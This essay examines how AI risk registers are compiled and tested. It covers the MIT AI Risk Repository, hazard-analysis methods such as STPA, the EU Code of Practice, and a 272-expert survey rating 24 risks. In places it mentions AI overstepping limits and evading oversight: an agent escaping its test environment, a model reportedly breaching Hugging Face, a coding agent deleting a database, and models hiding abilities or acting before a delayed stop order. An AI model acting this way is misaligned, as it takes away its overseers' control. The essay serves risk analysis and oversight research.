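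An earlier NASA programme provides better evidence. Thomas Kelly led the design of the Apollo lunar lander at Grumman. His memoir *Moon Lander* (2001) describes how mission planners worked through possible failures of the main spacecraft on the way to the Moon. They realised that the crew could survive several of these failures by using the lander as a lifeboat, but that it would need 10% to 15% more oxygen, water and electrical power. The lander was still only a design, so Grumman simply made the tanks larger. Six years later, in April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 and crippled the main spacecraft. All three astronauts survived by living in the lander for most of the journey home.

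Apollo 13's planners had considered what the crew would do if the main spacecraft stopped working. This covered causes that nobody had thought of, including the explosion. British planners, by contrast, had started from a particular disease, and their preparations were poorly suited to a different one. The 2026 guide moves some way towards the Apollo approach, since it says the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the disruption of essential services. But preparing for consequences also leaves gaps. The canisters that cleaned the air in Apollo 13's main spacecraft did not fit the lander's system, so the crew had to build an adapter from materials on board.

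Even this success is on record only because the emergency happened. If the planners' work had led someone to find the faulty oxygen tank before launch, Apollo 13 would probably have landed on the Moon, and nobody would have had a reason to ask which list had prevented the explosion.

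## How AI risk registers are compiled, what they cover and who uses them

The conservation scan was reviewed ten years later, but most lists of AI risks are too recent for a review like that. A team led from MIT had collected 65 of these lists by March 2025, and 60 of them dated from after 2020. There are now enough lists to compare with each other, though, and the comparison shows how much any one list leaves out.

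### How the MIT repository was made

The MIT AI Risk Repository is compiled from other lists of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail for readers to see where a risk could be omitted.

In April 2024 the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven servers where academics post papers before peer review. They looked for work in English that mentioned AI, a framework, taxonomy or review, and a risk, harm or hazard. The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 different articles. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and shows the most promising articles first. They stopped after 7,945 articles, when the last 50 had all been irrelevant, and left the other 9,343 unscreened.

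The software made at least one serious mistake. When the screening should have ended, one of the four key papers the team had picked as a check was still several thousand places down the queue. A different model put it among the first two. The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and nine from experts. The search alone would have missed more than half of them. If one in a thousand of the unread articles was relevant, the team missed another nine documents.

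The team included a document only if it proposed its own classification of AI risks and that classification applied across several places and industries. They excluded book chapters, theses and editorials, as well as anything about a single sector, product or kind of risk. These rules suit a map of the whole field, but the first paper about a new hazard will often cover only that hazard and so be excluded. The hazard is then left out until somebody includes it in a broader classification.

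Five people then copied out each document's risk categories and subcategories in the original wording, with descriptions and page numbers. As a result, the same danger can appear once for each document that lists it, and sometimes twice from one document, as both a category and a subcategory. The total is a count of entries, so the number of different hazards must be a good deal smaller.

The team sorted the entries by cause and by harm, because some lists described how AI becomes dangerous and others described the harm it does. For each classification, it started with an existing scheme and changed it where the risks did not fit. The classification by cause began with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and became a set of three questions.

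| Question | Share of entries | | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | Humans: 39% | AI: 41% | 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Yes: 34% | No: 35% | 31% |
| When does it happen? | Before deployment: 13% | After deployment: 62% | 25% |

These shares leave out 222 of the 1,612 entries then in the repository. The team found too little information to classify 135 of them and decided that the other 87 were not risks. The question about timing also has no obvious answer for a model that a company uses internally for months before releasing it, as with the escaping agent in the earlier example.

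The classification by domain began with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and others at DeepMind. It had six areas, such as misinformation and malicious use. Many risks did not fit, especially failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers. The team added a seventh domain and rearranged the rest, and the scheme now has 24 subdomains. A single reviewer classified each risk under only the subdomain that fitted best, even if it belonged in several.

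The team has continued to add frameworks since the first version:

| Version | Source frameworks | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

The first count comes from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), and the last from *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

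### What single lists leave out

The average document in the 2025 version covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covered one, and the broadest, a 2024 report on AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and others, covered 19 (79%). When the repository first came out, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework left out about 30% of the risks.

Some subdomains are in most lists and others in hardly any:

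| Subdomain | Share of documents that cover it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 21% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

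The earlier formula for panels of experts can also estimate how many subdomains a combination of lists covers, if p is the share of documents that cover a given subdomain. Across all 24 subdomains, two documents picked at random together cover about 13 on average, five cover 19 or 20, and ten cover 22. Koessler and Schuett's advice to keep at least two typologies is good but modest, because two lists picked at random would still miss nearly half the subdomains. A company would presumably do better by picking two broad lists. Even ten lists would probably miss AI welfare and multi-agent risks, which account for about two-thirds of the remaining gap.

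This is the most direct evidence that single lists omit a lot, but it could overstate or understate the gaps. If a paper on language models leaves out environmental damage, the omission may be a deliberate choice of scope, and it becomes an oversight only if somebody uses the paper as a complete checklist. However, a single entry is enough for a document to count as covering a subdomain, so one sentence on malware could count as covering cyberattacks and weapons, even if the document contains nothing about biology.

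A more basic problem is that the 24 subdomains came from the same documents they are used to assess, so the comparison cannot reveal a risk that all the documents missed. The subdomains reflect the combined opinion of people who write AI risk taxonomies, many of whom have read each other's work. The most common method in the 65 documents was a narrative review of existing literature, which 20 of them used. Another 25 did not explain their method in any detail.

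### Only what somebody has already published

The repository can contain only risks that someone has already written down. Its organisers don't claim otherwise, since they aimed to give people a common frame of reference. But this limit means that a larger repository is not necessarily better for finding new hazards.

Multi-agent risks are a good example. These arise when several AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or setting off failures in one another. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed 23 subdomains, none for these risks. The team added a 24th for them in 2025, when about three of the repository's documents covered the subject. Before then, a company that planned to run many agents together could have worked through every heading without being prompted to consider how the agents might affect each other.

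Between the first version and the latest, the number of entries more than doubled, but the number of subdomains rose by only one. These figures don't show whether the original headings already covered nearly everything or are so broad that almost any new risk fits under one of them. For example, "Lack of capability or robustness" would cover most of the ways a machine can fail.

New material can also take a long time to be added. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the nine frameworks that the team added that December. One was a British government paper on frontier AI, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which took two years to be added even though it was well known. Others covered robots, AI agents that do scientific research, and public chatbots, so narrower subjects do get included once somebody has classified their risks. Two of the nine were based on real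 incidents, one on 499 and the other on 135. The repository therefore covers some events that no taxonomist had predicted, but only after they happened.

### Working from the properties of a system

Analysts can examine each property of a system and ask what it could lead to, instead of collecting hazards that other people have named. HAZOP is a way of doing this for chemical plants, and a team can use it to analyse a pipe even if no published paper has discussed that pipe.

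Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose aspect-oriented hazard analysis for AI. An aspect is a property of the AI system or of the world it affects. They sort aspects into capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, affordances (the access, tools and resources that let the system act) and impact domains, such as people's privacy or the working of an ecosystem. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, on the PRA for AI project's website, lists 61 aspects.

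The assessor takes one aspect at a time and imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, with everything else unchanged. What harm does this make possible? The assessor then considers two kinds of answer, because a system can do damage by being good at something or by being bad at it. For reasoning, which is a group of eight aspects, the workbook offers examples at six levels of severity. Three of the levels are enough to show the idea:

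| Severity | The system reasons well | The system reasons badly |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | It helps to invent a scam that steals about $20 million | People rely on its outdated or flawed conclusions |
| Severe | Attackers use its planning against critical infrastructure | Its wrong ideas about causes lead to disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant |
| Globally catastrophic | It develops new weapons of mass destruction | Leaders follow its strategic advice, which overlooks a crucial possibility |

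Wisakanto and colleagues expect larger harms from AI systems that succeed at something nobody wanted than from systems that fail. They think existing tests handle failures better, because it is fairly easy to measure whether an answer is wrong.

The method would help with the escaping agent. One aspect of reasoning is pathfinding, which here can mean working out a route to a goal. If an assessor supposed that the agent was extremely good at this and had the same tools as before, they would soon have to ask what routes lead out of the test environment. If they supposed instead that it was bad at pathfinding, they might ask whether it could mistake somebody's real computer for part of the test. Either question could lead a team to check for forgotten connections.

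The assessor then looks at aspects in pairs, such as pathfinding with access control. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs, which is more than the number of entries in the MIT repository, although most pairs will not suggest a hazard. They also form 35,990 combinations of three. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can work through combinations of that size, and recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead. The assessor therefore relies on catalogues and discussion to find hazards like the earlier escape, which depended on three facts at once.

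For each hazard, the assessor writes out the steps from the property to the final harm, then estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely each step is. A simple version multiplies three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, multiply to 0.9%. The assessor would record only that the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because the workbook uses bands that each span a factor of ten to avoid false precision.

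When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons, and the workbook records the highest estimate that still stands after the discussion. This preserves a lone specialist's high rating, which a Delphi median would hide, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of five assessors independently has a one in ten chance of badly overrating a trivial risk, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will, and the discussion has to catch the error.

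The method also relies partly on existing lists. Its upper levels come from first principles, but its specific hazards come partly from the literature, and Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using the MIT repository for ideas. They warn that assessors may become anchored on the categories and examples they are given. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of expert time, as FMEA did in hospitals.

### Mapping who controls what

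System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control rather than capabilities. Mylius (2025) explains the method, which engineers already use in aviation, railways and defence, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. In STPA, these states are called hazards, though ISO uses the word differently. The analysts then draw a diagram showing the controllers, which may be people, teams or software, the commands each one gives and the information that comes back.

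Next, the analysts ask what happens if the controller fails to give a command, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. They ask this about every command, much as HAZOP analysts use guidewords. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) breaks each unsafe command into five parts: the controller, the command, the type of error, the circumstances, and the resulting hazard. Finally, the analysts work out why a controller might make the error, perhaps because information came late or the controller had a wrong idea of what the system was doing.

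STPA's main attraction is that it can identify losses that occur even when every component works properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that such losses are possible. A team using FMEA could easily miss them.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an invented but typical AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on published material from real developers. Their diagram shows three controllers (the safety team, the engineers and the agent itself) acting on the company's code. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. For example, the safety team might order the agent to stop only after it has done the damage.

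Carlucci and colleagues give two possible causes for that delay. The warning may wait in a queue, or the safety team may see the problem at once but need approval before acting. If monitoring takes half an hour to flag a problem, a fast agent can do a great deal in the meantime. Testing the model alone would not reveal this delay, because it arises within the company.

They also used a method for finding problems that build up during normal work. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions, switch off alerts that never catch anything, and leave the same few reviewers to check a growing amount of code. Each decision is reasonable by itself but weakens the safeguards, and because the decisions come from the same pressures, safeguards that looked independent can fail together. In another pattern, reviewers who read the agent's explanation of its code before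 the code itself tend to check whether the code does what the agent claims. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may do this.

A third method compared the control arrangements that developers publish with what a complete set would contain, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the published material described a power to pause or restrict a model without naming anyone who holds it. Someone inside each company may well hold that power, but outsiders cannot check. A register whose risks have no visible owner has the weakness that Balfe and colleagues warned about.

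### Do these methods find hazards that the catalogues lack?

None of these studies tested whether expert-agreed risk registers stop serious AI risks from being overlooked. Carlucci and colleagues argue persuasively that tests of models would miss what they found, but they do not compare their findings with a risk catalogue. Wisakanto and colleagues leave measuring hazard coverage to future work, and their workbook was still in early testing when they described it. They rate their own method "high" for covering threats to society and no rival above "medium", but these ratings are their own judgement.

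The best practical result that Mylius reports comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is impressive for so little work, but it rests on hindsight, like the Finnish study of process accidents, and it concerns ordinary software. No second team used a checklist for comparison, so we can't tell whether STPA was the reason the engineers found the defects.

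A fair test would take little work. People who took no part in the analysis could search the 1,725 entries for each of Carlucci and colleagues' hazards, scoring full, partial and missing matches as Potts and colleagues did in London. The result would depend heavily on how close a match they required. If a broad heading were enough, the catalogue would already cover an order to stop that comes too late, which fits under "loss of human agency and autonomy" in the MIT scheme. But an engineer who read that heading would not think to time how long an alert takes to reach the person on duty.

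The two kinds of list probably serve different purposes. A team can use a catalogue to notice a whole subject it had left out, such as the environment or AI welfare. An analysis of one company's controls can identify the particular delay or missing approval that would cause an accident there, but it will not identify harms outside its scope, which Carlucci and colleagues deliberately limited to the developer.

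Mylius argues that without a systematic method nobody can be very confident that a company has found every significant risk. This is right, but a method does not provide that confidence either, as the differences between Shebl's two hospital teams showed. Carlucci and colleagues also write that different analysts applying their methods to the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards.

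More recently, Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to generate possible causes of harm and another to group them, then reviewed the results themselves. Mylius sees using language models as an advantage because it saves experts' time. It should also produce longer lists. But language models learn from much of the same literature that the catalogues draw on, so they may well miss the same risks. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that using them can skew which scenarios people consider.

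### Lists that decide what people examine

Nobody has to use the MIT repository. Slattery and colleagues offer it to policymakers who write standards, auditors who plan inspections, and companies that want to check their own plans. Researchers have also surveyed 272 experts on its 24 subdomains. Other lists are much shorter but have more influence, because they determine which tests a developer runs.

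The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four systemic risks that a developer must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

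By a rough matching, the Code's four named risks fall within five or six of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. The Code also requires a developer to list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must consider what is known about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic and treats those the same way as the four named ones.

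The developer makes this decision itself, which is a weakness because it has a reason to find no extra risks. Each one brings more analysis, more testing and perhaps more safeguards. The Irish power stations had the opposite incentive, because a higher rating brought them money. The Code partly deals with this weakness by requiring developers to tell the EU's AI Office how they searched for other risks, so an official can at least ask why a company found none.

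A register can also name a risk without defining it clearly. Carlucci and colleagues note that the Code and California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks, both cover loss of control, but that neither defines it fully enough for consistent oversight. Some researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. Most existing frameworks concentrate on models that deceive people or pursue their own goals. A company could list loss of control and assess its models thoroughly for such behaviour, yet never examine other causes, such as problems with its alert queue or overworked reviewers.

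Companies' own frameworks concentrate on a few capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also covered harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise such frameworks for narrow threat models that leave out harm to social systems, combinations of capabilities, and interactions between several AI systems. Slattery and colleagues think the lack of an agreed set of risks makes developers' plans more likely to be incomplete.

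Short lists are defensible because good tests are expensive. These frameworks commit a company to stronger safeguards, or to holding a model back, once the model reaches some level of ability, and the company needs a test with a clear result to tell when that has happened. A company that promised to do this for 24 subdomains would probably do most of them badly. OpenAI therefore tracked a capability only if it met several conditions, including that the harm would be severe and that the company could measure the capability.

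The condition about measurement is the troublesome one, because often nobody yet knows how to measure a new hazard. OpenAI partly solved this with a second list of subjects for further research, which included models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. The list is a sensible place for a serious risk that has no test yet. But risks on it do not trigger the same safeguards, so it matters a great deal how a risk moves between the lists and who can propose the move.

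How a company draws up its list of risks matters as much as how long the list is. Mylius found that the companies' published frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. The approach they describe resembles the unstructured meetings that did worst in Graefe and Armstrong's comparison, although the companies may do more than they publish.

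Governments have to fit AI into registers designed for floods and power cuts. In its National Risk Register of 2023, the British government put AI among the chronic risks, meaning long-term problems that gradually weaken the economy, society or national security. That category suits some of the harm AI might do, such as a slow spread of false information, much better than it suits a sudden loss of control. The register gave acute risks a reasonable worst case, with a likelihood and an impact, but it gave chronic risks none. The AI entry therefore had no figures for how many people an uncontrolled system might harm, or how quickly officials would have to act. The pandemic assessments had at least included a scenario for new diseases, although it was far too mild.

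### The danger of a list that looks complete

A database with 1,725 entries looks complete, so a manager who has gone through it may feel entitled to stop looking for other risks, and a regulator may accept the finished checklist as proof of a search. Ziosi and colleagues raised this worry about taxonomies in general, and Wisakanto and colleagues describe anchoring, which is the same problem in an individual assessor. A short official list may be worse in practice because it affects budgets. If four risks are compulsory and the rest are optional, most staff will work on those four.

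Anchoring is a plausible worry, but it would count against registers only if people without one considered a wider range of risks. The coverage figures suggest that they don't. The 65 documents were written by people who had set out to classify AI risks, yet each covered only a third of the subdomains on average. A busy product team with no list is unlikely to do better. A team can also reduce anchoring by writing down its own ideas before opening the MIT repository, just as SWIFT teams leave their checklist until last.

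The usual remedy for gaps in a register is an open category, but one marked only "other" will mostly stay blank. The EU's Code makes an empty category harder to justify by setting out what to search, which evidence to consider and what to report afterwards. It would also help if someone other than the developer could add to the list, since an outsider doesn't have to pay for the extra tests.

Scheduled revision is the other remedy. Under the Code, developers reassess their frameworks at least once a year, whereas Koessler and Schuett suggest every three or six months. The repository has had gaps of four to eight months between versions. For a framework published at a random point in an eight-month gap, the average wait for the next version would be four months, but the wait for the British government's paper was two years. More frequent revision would not have helped much with that delay,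 which came from not finding the paper or not getting round to it.

The content of a register's revisions is more informative than their frequency. If a register's makers identify the new hazards in each version and state whether each came from an accident, a published paper or their own analysis, readers can judge whether the makers are anticipating problems or only recording them. If the last revision added ten hazards, all after accidents, the register is very likely still missing some.

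## What 272 experts agreed on when they rated 24 AI risks

The MIT repository collects AI risks without ranking them, so a company with limited staff still has to decide which to deal with first. In late 2025, some of the repository's makers asked a large panel to rate its 24 subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The survey is useful evidence of how experts compare the listed risks, but it provides much less evidence about risks the list omits.

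### Three rounds of questions

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for instance at an AI lab, government agency or think tank) or at least three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. They answered the first questionnaire in September 2025. In October and November they saw how the others had answered, with names removed, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

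Members rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments would take no extra measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make cost-effective efforts. The researchers kept the second description short because a detail such as a spending figure might have anchored people's answers. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

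The researchers also converted the points into an expected severity between 1 and 5. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

### What counted as a catastrophe

The survey's definition of "catastrophic" covered ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths counted, but so did financial losses of more than $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy, or a global loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied, so one catastrophic harm was enough for that rating.

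The financial threshold probably affected the ratings a lot. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently $100 billion spread over five years. Another pointed out that putting a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each out of work for a year would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because some risks already do more damage than that every year. But they left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell between the two levels, and one expert asked which to choose.

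It was also unclear whether experts should count all the harm involving AI or only the harm that AI adds. One expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, should the formula be blamed for all the resulting deaths? A reader, Vasco Grilo, raised a similar problem when *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo wondered whether AI had increased the risks or had just become associated with them because people are building it into almost everything.

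This makes the results easy to misreport. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But the experts' 20% estimate also includes futures in which AI-assisted cyberattacks cost $100 billion and kill nobody.

### The highest ratings

These five risks had the highest expected severity under business as usual:

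| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

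"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI with the wrong goals, or an accident.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

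Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference point, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The interval for false information already includes values above and below 10%. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth.

These figures can't be reliably combined into one overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But if the experts had the same few scenarios in mind throughout, the overall chance might be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The survey doesn't show where the answer lies between these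 extremes, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) advises against combining the figures at all.

The top five also depend on the scoring method. AI misalignment is not among them, although the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the figure for false information. Expected severity treats every step on the scale as equal, which is the same mistake as multiplying FMEA scores. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, while another is equally likely to cause negligible harm or a catastrophe. Both score 3, but the first costs at most $100 million and the second costs at least $50 billion on average, which is at least 500 times as much. For a register meant to catch the worst outcomes, the chance of catastrophe is a better guide.

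An average can also hide a lot of disagreement. With 71 raters, the wide interval for false information implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points around an average of 13%. That is roughly the spread you would get if 21 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 43% and the other 50 put it at zero. The real answers were no doubt less neatly split, but many experts must have been well below the average and a minority far above it.

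### Agreement about who, disagreement about how bad

The researchers set a threshold for consensus only for two other sets of questions. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI developers and users, were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. Answers counted as consensus if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

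This is much stricter than the common 70% cut-off, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The supplement puts the second condition at more than 50%, which 11 of 20 raters would satisfy, and its chart captions mention only the first condition. A reader can't tell which version the researchers used to mark each result.

The experts mostly agreed on who was vulnerable to the risks and who was responsible for addressing them. They thought AI users and the general public were highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and that companies supplying computing power and data were among the least vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

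The experts agreed much less often when a group's median rating was in the middle of the scale. They reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable" (5) and 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable" (3). The consensus rule may explain part of this difference. If the median is 5, more than half of the raters must have answered 5, which always meets the supplement's second condition, but a median of 3 can come from ratings spread across the whole scale.

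Saeri and colleagues argue that better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about who is vulnerable, whereas disagreements about responsibility often come from different values. One expert rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, reasoning that nobody holds judges responsible for the crimes that come before them. Another thought governments bore even more responsibility than companies because their job is to protect the public.

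The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity because such thresholds don't suit answers given as probability distributions. This is reasonable, but it means the best-known result, 18 risks out of 24, is an average and not something the experts agreed on. They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Disagreement was greater for AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record to anchor an estimate, than for risks like cybercrime.

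The comments on misalignment show that experts disagreed about basic questions. One expert expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a misaligned system to mount a long attack on critical infrastructure. Others denied that an AI has goals of its own. A third view was that it doesn't matter much whether it does, because a coding agent that deletes a company's database while trying to finish a job is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want, wherever that goal came from.

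### Whether the experts changed their minds

Saeri and colleagues give no figure for how far the ratings moved between rounds. They have published the data, so other researchers could calculate it. They should compare the same people's ratings across rounds, because 58 members did not complete all three and their absence could shift the averages even if nobody changed their mind.

The comments show that other people's reasons persuaded some members. One raised their rating of how vulnerable schools and universities are to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly" after considering what others had written. Another revised their scores for competitive dynamics because many severe scenarios seemed to start with companies cutting corners on safety. Several explicitly refused to change their ratings, including one who insisted that every group was at least highly vulnerable to false information,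 whatever the consensus.

Members saw a chart of all the ratings, an AI-written summary of the comments, and the comments themselves, which is much more than the bare medians that critics of the Delphi method complain about. Sackman's main worry was that members would drift towards the middle, but the forms came with each member's previous answers filled in, which made it easier to leave a rating unchanged. An unchanged rating could therefore reflect either a firm opinion or a lack of time.

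The panel finished its work eight months before an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios mentions the breach alongside the survey, and some panel members might now answer differently because of it. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey as AI improves. This would also show whether ratings change before such events or only after them.

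### Whether the experts worry too much

People who agree to take a long survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore the invitation. The researchers could track 826 people whom they had invited directly or other participants had nominated, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants presumably came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Participants rated only risks in their own fields, which may have raised the ratings further, because people often choose to work on a risk that already worries them.

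Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their defence is that comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that general forecasters don't have. The survey also contains a partial check, because it asked all 272 members to choose up to three risks from the whole list that worried them most:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
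| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Three of these are also in the top five for severity, so specialists' concern for their own subjects can't fully explain the ranking. But the choices were widely scattered. If the experts had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk, and even the most popular choice got only about twice that.

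This check also doesn't show whether a 20% chance of catastrophe is realistic. The form may have pushed the numbers up. An expert with no idea how severe a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe. If a quarter of the raters did this and everyone else put zero on catastrophe, the average would be 5%. None of the 24 risks fell below that level, even with mitigations.

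Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which forecasters gave much lower figures than the panel, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's highest figure is about 60 times the top of that range. Much of the gap could come from how catastrophe was defined, since one of the tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths and the panel's was only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

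In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. If the 272 experts' ratings were too high by a similar factor, the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would fall below 3%, and none of the 24 risks would reach 10%.

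Saeri and colleagues reply that their averages are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is not very reassuring, because 20% is within an order of magnitude of 2%. The platform question they cite is also about a different outcome, whether AI will cause a thousand deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable and require action. The frameworks it cites for this are American guidelines on dam safety. A 2% chance of a million deaths would surely be intolerable too, but a 2% chance of losing $100 billion over five years might not be, and the survey doesn't separate the two outcomes.

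Superforecasters could also be the ones who are wrong. They earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics, where past events are a reasonable guide. Both groups in the 2022 tournament thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did in July 2025. Slattery, one of the survey's organisers, tells Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results show what experts think is worth attention now rather than what will definitely happen.

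The ranking may be more reliable than the percentages. If all the experts exaggerate equally, the order of the risks will still be right. But different people rated each risk, so if weapons specialists exaggerate more than privacy specialists do, the order will be wrong too. Earlier surveys can't resolve this because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, few of them compared different AI risks systematically. The obvious test would be to have superforecasters rate the same 24 risks on the same scale.

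### No way to add a risk

Unlike most Delphi organisers, Saeri and colleagues started from a finished list, and they describe no step at which members could add risks. In such a survey, a risk missing from the list goes unrated no matter how many experts take part, even if a member mentions it in a comment.

The researchers chose the MIT categories partly because they needed "confidence that the full risk landscape was represented". In the supplement, they describe the categories as designed to cover everything without overlapping. They acknowledge in the paper that some categories overlap, and the survey could not test whether the categories cover everything. The panel was also closely connected to the people who write such lists. Saeri and Slattery worked on both the repository and the survey, and the paper's co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, include Mylius and Ziosi. A blind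 spot shared across the field would probably affect both the list and the ratings.

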